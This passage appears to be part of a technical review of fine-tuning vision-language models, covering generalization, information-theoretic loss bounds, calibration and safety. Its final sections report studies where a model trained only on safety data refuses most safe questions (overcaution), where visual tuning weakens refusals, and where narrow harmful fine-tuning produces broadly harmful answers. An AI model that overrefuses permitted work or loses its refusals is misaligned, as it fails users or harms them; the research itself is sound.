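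*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes that, in language models, SFT can match or beat RL under shift if the training data suit the purpose. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, in a simplified model, that SFT generalises to new problems if each method needed to solve them makes up at least a minimum share of its training answers. In that model, RL depends less on this condition because it explores and ends up with a more balanced mix of answers. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) also attributes RL's lower rate of forgetting to the data. RL trains on answers that the model itself produced, which already have a fairly high probability under its weights.

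Better data do not always close the gap. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained text-only models on one task and tested them on related ones. All three recipes that included SFT made the model worse than it was before training, while all three that used only RL improved it. SFT followed by RL did worse than RL alone, whereas Chu and colleagues reported that SFT prepared the model for RL. Training on a more varied task raised Qwen3-8B's SFT score from −0.377 to −0.024, which was still below both the untrained model's 0.108 and a trivial baseline.

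RL can also do worse than SFT. In *MMDynOpt-Agent*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on questions from medicine, finance and science, using SFT and GRPO as baselines for their own system. On six datasets not used in training, the SFT model gave exactly the right answer to 23.7% of questions, the GRPO model to 15.0% and the untrained model to 5.7%. More than half of the difference between SFT and GRPO came from one set of pathology questions, and GRPO was slightly ahead on two mathematics and physics sets. SFT also did better on the nine training datasets, by 25.8% to 14.6%, so GRPO had not learned the training tasks well.

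The untrained model's low score may explain why. If a model has a 5.7% chance of answering each question correctly, all eight of its attempts will fail on about 62% of questions, and with a reward of 1 or 0 those questions contribute nothing to GRPO. SFT can learn from the reference answer to every question.

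## Predicting and reducing the loss with information theory

The studies described so far measured losses by testing models on shifted data, which requires that data and its correct answers. In *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, Oh and colleagues instead derived a limit on the loss from how much the images and questions differ. Three of them then used the theory to design a training method called Vittle. Both papers study broad instruction tuning, so their results apply only indirectly to fine-tuning on one small dataset.

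### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a query $X$ (an image and a question) and an answer $Y$, it is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The fraction compares how often a query and an answer occur together with how often they would if they were independent.

Suppose half of a set of tissue patches contain tumour, and a model labels 80% of each kind correctly. The two correct combinations of patch and answer each have probability 0.4, and the two incorrect ones each have 0.1. If the answers were unrelated to the patches, all four would have probability 0.25. The mutual information is therefore

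$$2 \times 0.4 \log_2\frac{0.4}{0.25} + 2 \times 0.1 \log_2\frac{0.1}{0.25} \approx 0.54 - 0.26 = 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

A perfect model scores 1 bit, and a model that always answers "normal" scores 0.

These scores are not comparable between datasets. If only one patch in 20 contains tumour, even perfect answers carry just 0.29 bits, because there is less to find out. Oh and colleagues therefore subtract the mutual information between the queries and the reference answers, and call the result effective mutual information (EMI):

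$$\mathrm{EMI} = I(X;Y_{\text{model}}) - I(X;Y_{\text{reference}})$$

They compare this to effective robustness, which is also meant to separate a model's performance from the properties of the test set. The table shows the formula's results for three invented test sets.

| Test set | Model's answers (bits) | Reference answers (bits) | EMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar hospital, half tumour, 90% correct | 0.53 | 1.00 | −0.47 |
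| New hospital, half tumour, 80% correct | 0.28 | 1.00 | −0.72 |
| Another clinic, 1 in 20 tumour, all correct | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The effective mutual information difference (EMID) is the EMI on in-distribution data minus the EMI on shifted data. For the new hospital, it is 0.25 bits. A higher EMID means the shift did more damage.

EMI can be high even when every answer is wrong. A model that calls every tumour "normal" and every normal patch "tumour" also scores 1 bit, so its EMI is 0, the same as a perfect model's. Oh and colleagues prove that EMI is close to a measure of how much a judge prefers the model's answers to the references, but only for models whose answers resemble the references. The gap between the two measures can be as large as $\delta + 4.4\,\delta^{1/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the model's answers and the references. Even $\delta = 10^{-8}$ allows a gap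 of 0.44.

### The limit on the loss

The main theorem states that EMID cannot exceed

$$\hat H\left(\sqrt{D(P_v, Q_v)} + \sqrt{D(P_t, Q_t)}\right) + 8\,\Delta^{1/4}$$

- $P_v$ and $Q_v$ are the distributions of images in the familiar and shifted data, and $P_t$ and $Q_t$ are the distributions of questions.
- $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and largest for distributions that do not overlap.
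- $\hat H$ is the highest uncertainty about the answer to any single query, counting both the correct answer's and the model's.
- $\Delta$ measures how far the model's overall mix of answers is from the mix of reference answers, on both datasets.

Image shift and question shift each raise the limit, and their effects add up.

The most important assumption is that the right answer to a given image and question is the same in both datasets. This assumption would fail if one hospital counted a few isolated cancer cells as tumour and another did not. The theorem also assumes that, in both datasets, the same images go with each question and the same questions go with each image.

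Taken literally, these extra conditions rule out most of the cases of interest. If the questions stay the same and each question keeps the same mix of images, the overall mix of images cannot change either. This excludes a pure image shift, such as a new scanner, although Oh and colleagues present such a shift as a special case of the theorem. Their general theorem drops all the assumptions and adds a term for each kind of change. An intermediate version compares images and questions jointly and needs only the assumption about right answers.

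The limit is also far above typical losses. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the later paper estimated an average EMID of 0.026 over 27 shifts. If $\Delta$ were only 0.01, the limit's last term alone would be 2.5. A developer therefore can't use the limit to show that a shift is safe, but the limit could still help rank shifts if it rises and falls with the loss.

### The test on 61 shifts

Oh and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, each in a 7B and a 13B version. The familiar data were 90 open-ended questions about photographs similar to those used in instruction tuning. They created 34 synthetic shifts by blurring the images or adding frost, and by introducing typing errors or replacing words. They created 27 natural shifts by using more unusual images at three levels of difficulty and translating the questions into six languages.

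To estimate mutual information, they converted every image, question and answer into a vector with small pretrained encoders, and averaged the image and question vectors to represent each query. They then trained a small network to predict the answer's vector from the query's. The estimate is the mean log-probability that the network gives to each query's own answer, minus the mean log-probability over all pairings of queries and answers. They estimated the Jensen–Shannon divergences from the same encoders' vectors.

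They compared EMI with the win rate against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4. GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers, using written descriptions instead of the images themselves.

| Correlation | Synthetic shifts | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| EMI and win rate, range over four models | 0.65 to 0.79 | 0.46 to 0.72 |
| EMID and its limit, all models together | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The limit accounts for about 56% of the variance in EMID on synthetic shifts but only 32% on natural ones. The results also depend on the estimator. Over 12 combinations of estimator and encoder, the correlation between EMI and win rate on natural shifts ranged from 0.27 to 0.91, and 5 of the 48 results were not statistically significant. The correlation between EMID and its limit ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 over 24 combinations.

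Once the estimator was trained, calculating EMI for all four models on the 90 questions took about 15 seconds, compared with 33 minutes for judging by GPT-4o. A simplified limit that omits $\Delta$ needs no reference answers and had a moderate correlation with EMID. However, a large shift makes a loss possible without guaranteeing one, which is consistent with the pathology study, where performance did not drop at the more distant hospital.

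### Models fine-tuned on 5,000 dialogues

Li, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, applied the theory to a case closer to narrow fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eleven text-only language models on about 5,000 dialogues in which the model plays a real person for an English-speaking user. They then tested the models with users from five other language backgrounds, with fictional characters, and with longer or slightly altered dialogues.

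Plain EMI and EMID correlated only weakly with the scores of language-model judges. Li and colleagues attribute this to the input, which combines a user's profile, a character and a conversation, making it hard for the estimator to predict the answer. When they trained another model to write out how these parts lead to the answer, the correlations became strong. The extra computation reduces the advantage over using a judge.

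Their version of the limit correlated with the measured loss at 0.63 for new users and 0.45 for both new characters and altered dialogues, but the correlation for altered dialogues was not statistically significant. They say that the limit is "not quite tight in theory". For one model, the estimated limit varied only from 0.101 to 0.115 over all eleven shifts. Reinforcement learning was the only training method that lowered the limit in most cases, while adding synthetic dialogues gave inconsistent results.

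### How Vittle works

The image and question terms in the original limit depend only on the data, so no training method can reduce them. Oh and colleagues therefore based Vittle on a version of the limit written in terms of the model's internal features. If a photograph and a blurred copy of it produce similar features, the new image term is small.

The new limit has an extra term for differences between the datasets that the features don't capture. The proof shows that the divergence between the inputs equals the divergence between the features plus half of this extra quantity, so any shift missing from the features is included in the extra term. Oh and colleagues ignore that term because the model's answers depend on the input only through its features. This is reasonable for the model's own answers, but it means the theory motivates Vittle without guaranteeing that Vittle lowers the full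 limit.

Vittle uses the information bottleneck, a principle for learning features $Z$ that keep what is useful for the answer and discard the rest of the input:

$$\max\; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X)$$

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large model, so Vittle maximises an approximation that never exceeds the true value. It adds a small module after layer 24 of the 32 layers in the 7B language model, which does the following for every image and question token:

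1. A small network reads the token's feature vector $z$ and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each number in it. Image tokens and question tokens have separate networks.
2. The module draws a noisy copy, $\tilde z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution.
3. It mixes the plain and noisy vectors, $\hat z = (1-w)z + w\tilde z$, and passes the result to the remaining layers. During training $w$ rises from 0 to 0.5, and in use it stays at 0.5.

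The training loss is the usual next-token loss plus a penalty on the noisy copy. For each number in the vector, the penalty is proportional to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma^2\right)$$

The penalty is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, because the noisy copy is then pure noise and contains no information about the input. With $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, it is about 2.3. Every detail the model transmits in this copy therefore adds to the penalty, and helps only if it improves the model's answers. A second version of Vittle learns the distribution that the penalty pulls towards instead of using the standard normal.

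The plain vector makes up half the mixture and is not penalized, so the bottleneck is only partial. Training failed to converge when $w$ was 0.75 or 1, perhaps because the noisy copy alone did not contain enough information for the model to write an answer.

### Results on 30 shifts

Oh and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on its usual 665,000 instruction examples, with and without Vittle. They tested both models on the same 90 questions and on 27 altered versions of that set. Nine altered the image, nine altered the question, and nine combined a damaged image with a question translated into Arabic, Greek or Hindi. Three further test sets contained unusual questions from real users. The scores are GPT-4o's rating of the model's answers as a percentage of its rating of the reference answers.

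| Test data | Ordinary tuning | Vittle, fixed distribution | Vittle, learned distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered questions and images | 77.8 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Nine image changes | 73.4 | 74.2 | 73.9 |
| Nine question changes | 72.2 | 74.1 | 73.0 |
| Nine combined changes | 62.3 | 64.4 | 62.7 |
| LLaVA-Bench in-the-wild | 51.6 | 52.2 | 54.6 |
| LLaVA-Bench Wilder | 156.9 | 166.1 | 168.8 |
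| WildVision-Bench | 60.0 | 59.7 | 60.4 |

The version with the fixed distribution gained an average of 1.6 points on the 27 altered sets and lost 1.7 on the unaltered one. The gains were larger for stronger alterations. The learned version did better on real users' questions, with its largest gain on LLaVA-Bench Wilder. Scores on that set are hard to interpret, because a value above 150 means the judge rated LLaVA's answers more than 1.5 times as high as the references.

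The benefit also varied with the model. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the average gains on the altered sets were 1 point or less. On Prism-7B, which uses different image encoders, the fixed version raised the score for combined changes from 53.8 to 63.2 but added only 0.9 points for image changes. In a test of whether LLaVA-1.5-7B reports objects that are not in the picture, accuracy on altered images rose from 84.1% to 85.0%. Average accuracy on four general multiple-choice benchmarks hardly changed.

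Vittle reduced the divergence between the features of altered and unaltered inputs from 0.068 to less than 0.05. But its fixed version, which scored best on altered inputs, lowered EMID only from 0.026 to 0.025. The learned version lowered EMID to 0.021, but its scores improved less, so the version with the lower EMID was not the better one here.

Two methods that train a model to encode more visual information, the opposite of what a bottleneck does, scored below ordinary tuning on image changes and combined changes. LoRA did much worse, scoring 39.7 on combined changes. Vittle added about 20% to training time and almost nothing to the time needed to answer a question.

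### Broad tuning and narrow fine-tuning

These experiments show that a bottleneck can make a general assistant somewhat less sensitive to noise, typing errors and translation. They do not test whether it preserves the assistant's other abilities during fine-tuning on one small dataset. Of the 30 shifts, 27 are altered copies of the same 90 questions. Oh and colleagues say that the bottleneck principle alone does not guarantee good results on data from completely different domains.

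A bottleneck could make narrow fine-tuning worse, because it favours information that predicts the training answers. With 665,000 varied examples, most of what a question asks matters for some answer. But if every example asks whether a patch contains tumour, the wording of the question doesn't help predict the answer, so the penalty pushes the model to discard it. Even without such a penalty, Qwen2.5-VL learned to pick class names regardless of the question after fine-tuning on a single question about ImageNet.

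The noise Vittle adds to compress the image is also the same whatever the user asks, because LLaVA places the image tokens before the question and each token can draw only on earlier ones. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), a study of small robot models, suggests that this matters. A penalty of the same kind on each image token lowered success on the LIBERO tasks, while a module that passed on only a few image vectors, chosen according to the instruction, raised success from 83.2% to 97.0%. Changing only the instruction altered these vectors by 49.7%, against 5.4% when the model received all the image tokens. LIBERO measures success on robot tasks, not resistance to noisy images, so the result doesn't contradict Vittle's gains, but it shows that how a model compresses its input can matter more than whether it compresses it at all.

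*Information-Regularized Attention for Visual-Centric Reasoning* (2026) also uses the bottleneck, to regularise the layers inside a vision-language model. *Rethinking Layer-Wise Information Allocation for Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (2026) is closer to narrow fine-tuning, since it trains only a few added vectors (prompts) on top of a frozen image model. It warns that training so few parameters may amplify patterns specific to one dataset, and uses the bottleneck to control what the prompts contribute at each layer.

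Compression does not address failures where the features contain the right information but the model can't put it into words, as happened when LLaVA classified ImageNet photographs. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) derives a limit for this kind of failure, based on how much information a text-trained decoder can extract from image or speech features. The limit is informative for images but too loose to be useful for speech.

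## Confidence and safety behaviour after fine-tuning

Most of the studies so far measured accuracy, which shows how often a model is wrong but not which answers are likely to be wrong. A user who checks only the doubtful answers has to rely on the model's confidence, and fine-tuning can make that confidence misleading even when accuracy hardly changes. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, which accuracy does not measure.

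### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin $B_m$ with the share of its answers that are right:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The table applies this to an invented tumour classifier that labels 1,000 patches at each of two hospitals.

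| Hospital | Patches in bin | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 800 | 95% | 94% | 1 point |
| Familiar | 200 | 65% | 60% | 5 points |
| New | 700 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| New | 300 | 65% | 55% | 10 points |

At the familiar hospital, ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.018. At the new one, it is 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.135.

Suppose a pathologist reviews every patch that the classifier labels with less than 90% confidence. At the familiar hospital, 48 errors go unreviewed. At the new one, 140 do, although the pathologist reviews more patches. If the classifier's confidence had fallen along with its accuracy, the pathologist would have reviewed many of those errors and might also have noticed that the classifier was less accurate there. An obviously wrong answer, such as LLaVA's "The airplane is 8", does less harm because the user can discard it.

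A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence does not help identify wrong answers. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. This model's AUROC is 50%, the same as if its confidence were assigned at random.

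### Calibration of fine-tuned CLIP

In *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Lim and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and measured expected calibration error (ECE) on the five natural shifts. They also proposed their own method, CaRot.

| Method | ImageNet ECE | Shifted accuracy (%) | Shifted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.057 | 58.4 | 0.074 |
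| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.088 | 57.5 | 0.219 |
| The same, with weight averaging | 0.071 | 62.4 | 0.121 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.046 | 57.5 | 0.126 |
| LP-FT | 0.051 | 59.9 | 0.147 |
| Finetune like you pretrain | 0.064 | 59.4 | 0.184 |
| Lipsum-FT | 0.038 | 61.0 | 0.091 |
| CaRot | 0.047 | 62.6 | 0.079 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy under distribution shift by less than one percentage point but tripled the calibration error. The worst case was ImageNet-A, where the fine-tuned model classified 44% of images correctly with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30. If the model was overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence on ImageNet-A was about 74%.

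Weight averaging more than recovered the lost accuracy but removed only about two thirds of the added expected calibration error (ECE). Temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by one number fitted on familiar data, halved ECE on ImageNet but left it at 0.126 under shift. It applies the same correction to every image, and shifted images may need a larger one. It slightly worsened the calibration of Lipsum-FT and CaRot under shift.

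Based on five fine-tuning methods and 11 datasets, *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) attributes poor calibration to a mismatch between the change in a model's scores and the change in its accuracy. For example, a model becomes overconfident if fine-tuning widens the lead of its top score far more than it improves accuracy.

### The bound behind CaRot

Oh and colleagues derived a limit on calibration error under shift for yes-or-no classifiers:

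$$\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}} \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{ID}} + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \Delta + \text{a term that shrinks with more data}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average squared distance between the model's probabilities and those of a calibrated predictor, and $d$ is the number of features. The smallest singular value of the features' normalised covariance matrix, $\sigma_{\min}$, is close to zero when some features nearly duplicate others. $\Delta$ is the lowest combined error any single predictor could reach on both datasets. A second inequality puts the same limit on the squared classification error plus a term for how extreme the predictions are. Accuracy and calibration under shift should therefore benefit from varied features and good calibration on familiar data, both of which a developer can measure without shifted data.

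The proof assumes that each feature individually has the same distribution in both datasets and that only the combinations of features change. A scanner that darkens every slide would break this assumption. The bound is also too loose to give a useful numerical estimate. The smallest singular value of a normalised covariance matrix is at most 1, so the second term is at least $d$, while the error being bounded can never exceed 1. The support for the idea comes from experiments on 111 small networks trained on simulated data, in which the two quantities correlated strongly with classification and calibration error under shift.

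CaRot turns the two terms into training penalties. One pushes the columns of the image encoder's last matrix toward right angles, which makes the features less redundant. The other pushes the model's predictions toward those of a moving-average teacher. The teacher's targets depend on the image and the other options, so a photograph of a dog gets a less certain target when the other options include a wolf than when they are all vehicles.

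Most of the improvement in calibration under distribution shift came from the teacher. Expected calibration error (ECE) on shifted data was 0.184 with the contrastive loss alone, 0.180 with the right-angle penalty added, 0.077 with the teacher added, and 0.079 with both added.

TRACER, whose teacher averages the whole training run, improves on CaRot only slightly. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues report a shifted ECE of 0.073 on ViT-B/16, against 0.079 for CaRot. On ViT-L/14 the two were equal to within 0.001, and TRACER was less well calibrated on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP has a shifted ECE of 0.074 on ViT-B/16 and 0.071 on ViT-L/14. The best methods therefore make CLIP more accurate but leave it roughly as well calibrated under shift as it was before fine-tuning.

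### Right answers from the wrong part of the image

A model can also be right for a bad reason, for example by recognising a hat from the person wearing it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, checked for this in CLIP and two similar models, ALBEF and BLIP. They computed a heat map of the regions that influenced each prediction and called the evidence valid if at least half of the map's total fell on the object. They then calculated two ratios:

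- **Prediction trustworthiness** is the share of right answers that rest on valid evidence.
- **Inference reliability** is the share of answers with valid evidence that are right.

The table averages four models over four datasets, in percent.

| Method | Accuracy | Prediction trustworthiness | Inference reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 53.7 | 71.3 | 56.7 |
| Linear probe | 72.5 | 64.8 | 75.7 |
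| Finetune like you pretrain | 81.0 | 68.0 | 81.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.6 | 67.0 | 83.5 |

Full fine-tuning lowered trustworthiness, the share of right answers that rest on valid evidence, in 13 of the 16 model-dataset combinations. The drop can look worse than it is, because fine-tuning also adds many right answers. For CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the published figures imply that right answers with valid evidence rose from 55% to 67% of all images, while those with invalid evidence rose from 8% to 14%. The model improved overall, but a larger share of its right answers depended on image backgrounds, which may differ in other data.

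Both effects persisted when Wang and colleagues distorted the images with noise and similar corruptions, but they did not test natural shifts such as sketches. Heat maps also show only approximately what caused a prediction. On ImageNet, the researchers marked objects with boxes, so any background inside a box counted as valid.

### Reading confidence from a written answer

Because a multimodal LLM assigns probabilities to tokens and not to whole answers, researchers have several ways of arriving at one confidence score.

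The least compute-intensive way to estimate a model's confidence is to multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens, or to average their logarithms so that long answers are not penalised. This works well for yes-or-no answers, but for longer ones it mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. A model might give "a large tumour" and "a big tumour" a probability of 0.4 each, and so seem unsure even though both answers mean the same thing.

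Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. This takes several times as much compute, and a model that always makes the same mistake appears certain. Fine-tuning may make this problem worse, since Dang and colleagues found that it made a text-only model's repeated attempts nearly identical.

The model can also state its confidence as a number, such as "90% sure". This works with proprietary models whose probabilities users cannot see, but the number is generated text, and training may never have made it match the model's accuracy.

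Any of these scores allows selective prediction, in which the model abstains when its confidence is below a chosen threshold. High accuracy does not guarantee that this works. According to *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025), multimodal models that match human accuracy on VQAv2 are still poor at choosing which questions to skip. *SIEVES* (2026) uses a separate scorer that reads the question, the image, the model's reasoning with the image crops it relied on, and the final answer. Its confidence score therefore depends partly on visual evidence, which Wang and colleagues found fine-tuned CLIP models more often got wrong.

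### Multimodal LLMs as released

Researchers have studied calibration much less in vision-language models than in ordinary classifiers, according to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026). It summarises earlier findings that GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision were overconfident, and that some models' stated confidence was nearly 100% for objects that were not in the picture.

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) compares stated confidence across many models released by early 2025. Most were overconfident over a wide range of confidence levels. Models trained to reason about images were better calibrated than models trained to reason mainly in text or only to follow instructions, and OpenAI's o3 was well calibrated on every task. These results describe models before further fine-tuning, and they vary too much to assume that a given starting model is calibrated.

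### Confidence after fine-tuning

The clearest comparison of models before and after ordinary fine-tuning uses text-only models. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests twelve confidence scores on text generation tasks before and after supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning worsened calibration about as often as it improved it (112 and 104 of 216 cases). The scores also depended on how close an input was to the training data, regardless of answer quality. A threshold chosen before fine-tuning may therefore fail afterwards.

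This pattern differs from CLIP's, where ordinary fine-tuning raised ECE on all five shifted sets. The results are not directly comparable, though, because the study that found this pattern measured how well the scores rank answers by quality, whereas ECE measures how closely the scores match actual accuracy.

Training aimed at calibration does better. *VL-Calibration* (2026) lowered the ECE of Qwen3-VL-4B from 0.421 to 0.098 and of the 8B model from 0.204 to 0.071. It also raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points over the best competing method, and the gains extended to subjects outside the training distribution. *Refine and Align* (2025) adds a calibration term to the loss when fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B on visual questions, so a developer could calibrate a model during task training instead of afterwards.

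*CALIBER* (2026) trains confidence in text-only models on mathematics problems and tests it on science and general-knowledge questions. The method remained better calibrated than most alternatives on these questions, though the paper treats the results from one of the three test sets, SimpleQA, separately because it was so different.

The problem is clearer in robot models. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) points out that the probability of an action token measures how typical a movement is of the demonstrations, and that nothing in training links it to task success. The study covers 22 combinations of model and task suite on LIBERO, but each model was fine-tuned on the suite it was tested on, so the results describe calibration on familiar tasks. *VLAConf* (2026) instead trains an estimate of task success. On a real robot, its calibration stayed fairly stable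 on the easiest of three tasks, but calibration errors were larger on the two harder ones.

### Refusals after visual instruction tuning

The chat model inside a multimodal LLM has usually learned to refuse harmful requests before developers fine-tune it on images and instructions. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, tested whether the model still refuses them afterwards. They sent the same text-only requests to the chat models and to the multimodal LLMs built from them. The table shows the percentage of requests each model did not refuse.

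| Model | Harmful requests | Unsafe questions | Safe questions that sound unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, a chat model | 3.3 | 9.5 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, built from it | 6.5 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| The same, trained with LoRA | 10.6 | 31.0 | 88.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, harmful examples removed | 5.8 | 22.5 | 83.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model | 0.0 | 3.0 | 68.4 |
| MiniGPT-v2, built from it | 19.0 | 16.5 | 88.8 |

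Visual instruction tuning made both models answer more questions. LLaVA's answer rate rose by 17 points on both unsafe questions and safe ones (such as how to "shoot" a photo), which suggests that the model became more compliant in general without losing its ability to tell the two apart. The scoring method counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer, so some of the answers to unsafe questions may have been harmless.

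A classifier flagged 247 harmful examples in LLaVA's training data, a tiny share of the total. Removing them made the model safer, but not as safe as Vicuna. The removal also closed most of the safety gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, so LoRA had probably learned more from the few harmful examples.

Zong and colleagues then built VLGuard, about 3,000 instructions and suitable replies for 2,000 images. They used it to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5-7B further, with these results:

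| Data added | Harmful request, harmless image | Harmful image | Safe text questions that sound unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 72.6 | 91.2 |
| VLGuard alone | 0.5 | 0.0 | 41.6 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples | 0.9 | 0.2 | 80.8 |
| Text-only safety data and 5,000 ordinary examples | 85.1 | 56.6 | |

Training on safety data alone made the model refuse more than half of the safe questions. This is the same kind of failure as overfitting to a single question, because a model that sees mostly refusals can learn to refuse regardless of the request. Adding ordinary examples to the training data largely prevented this, even when those examples contained no images.

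The last row shows that refusals learned from text did not carry over to images, although the same data eliminated answers to plain harmful text requests. Refusals did carry over between kinds of harm. When Zong and colleagues left privacy out of the training data, the model still refused every harmful privacy image in their test. The VLGuard test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the near-zero rates may overstate the model's performance on other images. On a separate test that hides instructions inside pictures, the rate of harmful answers also fell from 90% to zero. Attackers with access to the model's weights could still raise it, though not to its original level.

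### Narrow harmful data

LLaVA's training data were broad and almost entirely harmless. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, studied narrow, harmful data by fine-tuning Gemma3-4B with LoRA on 1,500 photographs of faces paired with racially stereotyped answers. Earlier work had shown that a language model fine-tuned only to write insecure code may also give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

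Gulati and Raval then tested the model on 250 questions about everyday photographs and 150 text prompts, none of them from the training topic. Another model scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 100, and they kept the worst of three answers to each question. On the photographs, the starting model averaged 1.4. After fine-tuning, the average was 39.1 at LoRA rank 8, 70.7 at rank 128 and 71.4 at rank 256. A higher rank lets the LoRA correction change the weights in more directions, and here it let the model learn more of the harmful behaviour.

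On text prompts, the rank-8 model scored only 1.2 and the rank-128 model 41.2. A developer who tested the rank-8 model with text alone would have found nothing wrong. Gulati and Raval conclude that text-only tests underestimate the damage. However, the difference between the text and image results may come from the training data rather than from images themselves. Every harmful training example included a photograph, so a question with a photograph resembles the training data more than a text prompt does. Many everyday photographs also show people, whom the model had learned to stereotype. Training on a text-only version of the data would help separate these explanations.

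Mixing the harmful examples with harmless ones gave limited protection. With only 10% harmful data, the reported score was still 39.1. The paper gives the same score and margin of error for the rank-8 model trained on harmful data alone, so one of the two scores may be a copying error.

Neither of the two remedies they tried removed the behaviour. A second round of fine-tuning, on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated topic, lowered the rank-128 model's score from 70.7 to 40.8. The other remedy, steering, leaves the weights alone. It takes the average difference $c$ between the fine-tuned and starting models' activations at one layer and subtracts a multiple of it while the model writes:

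$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\, c$$

The best steering setting lowered the score to 50.4. At another layer, the same strength left it at 69.1, probably because the answers became less coherent. Steering also requires a copy of the starting model to compute $c$. Both remedies were tested on a single 4B model after one round of harmful training.
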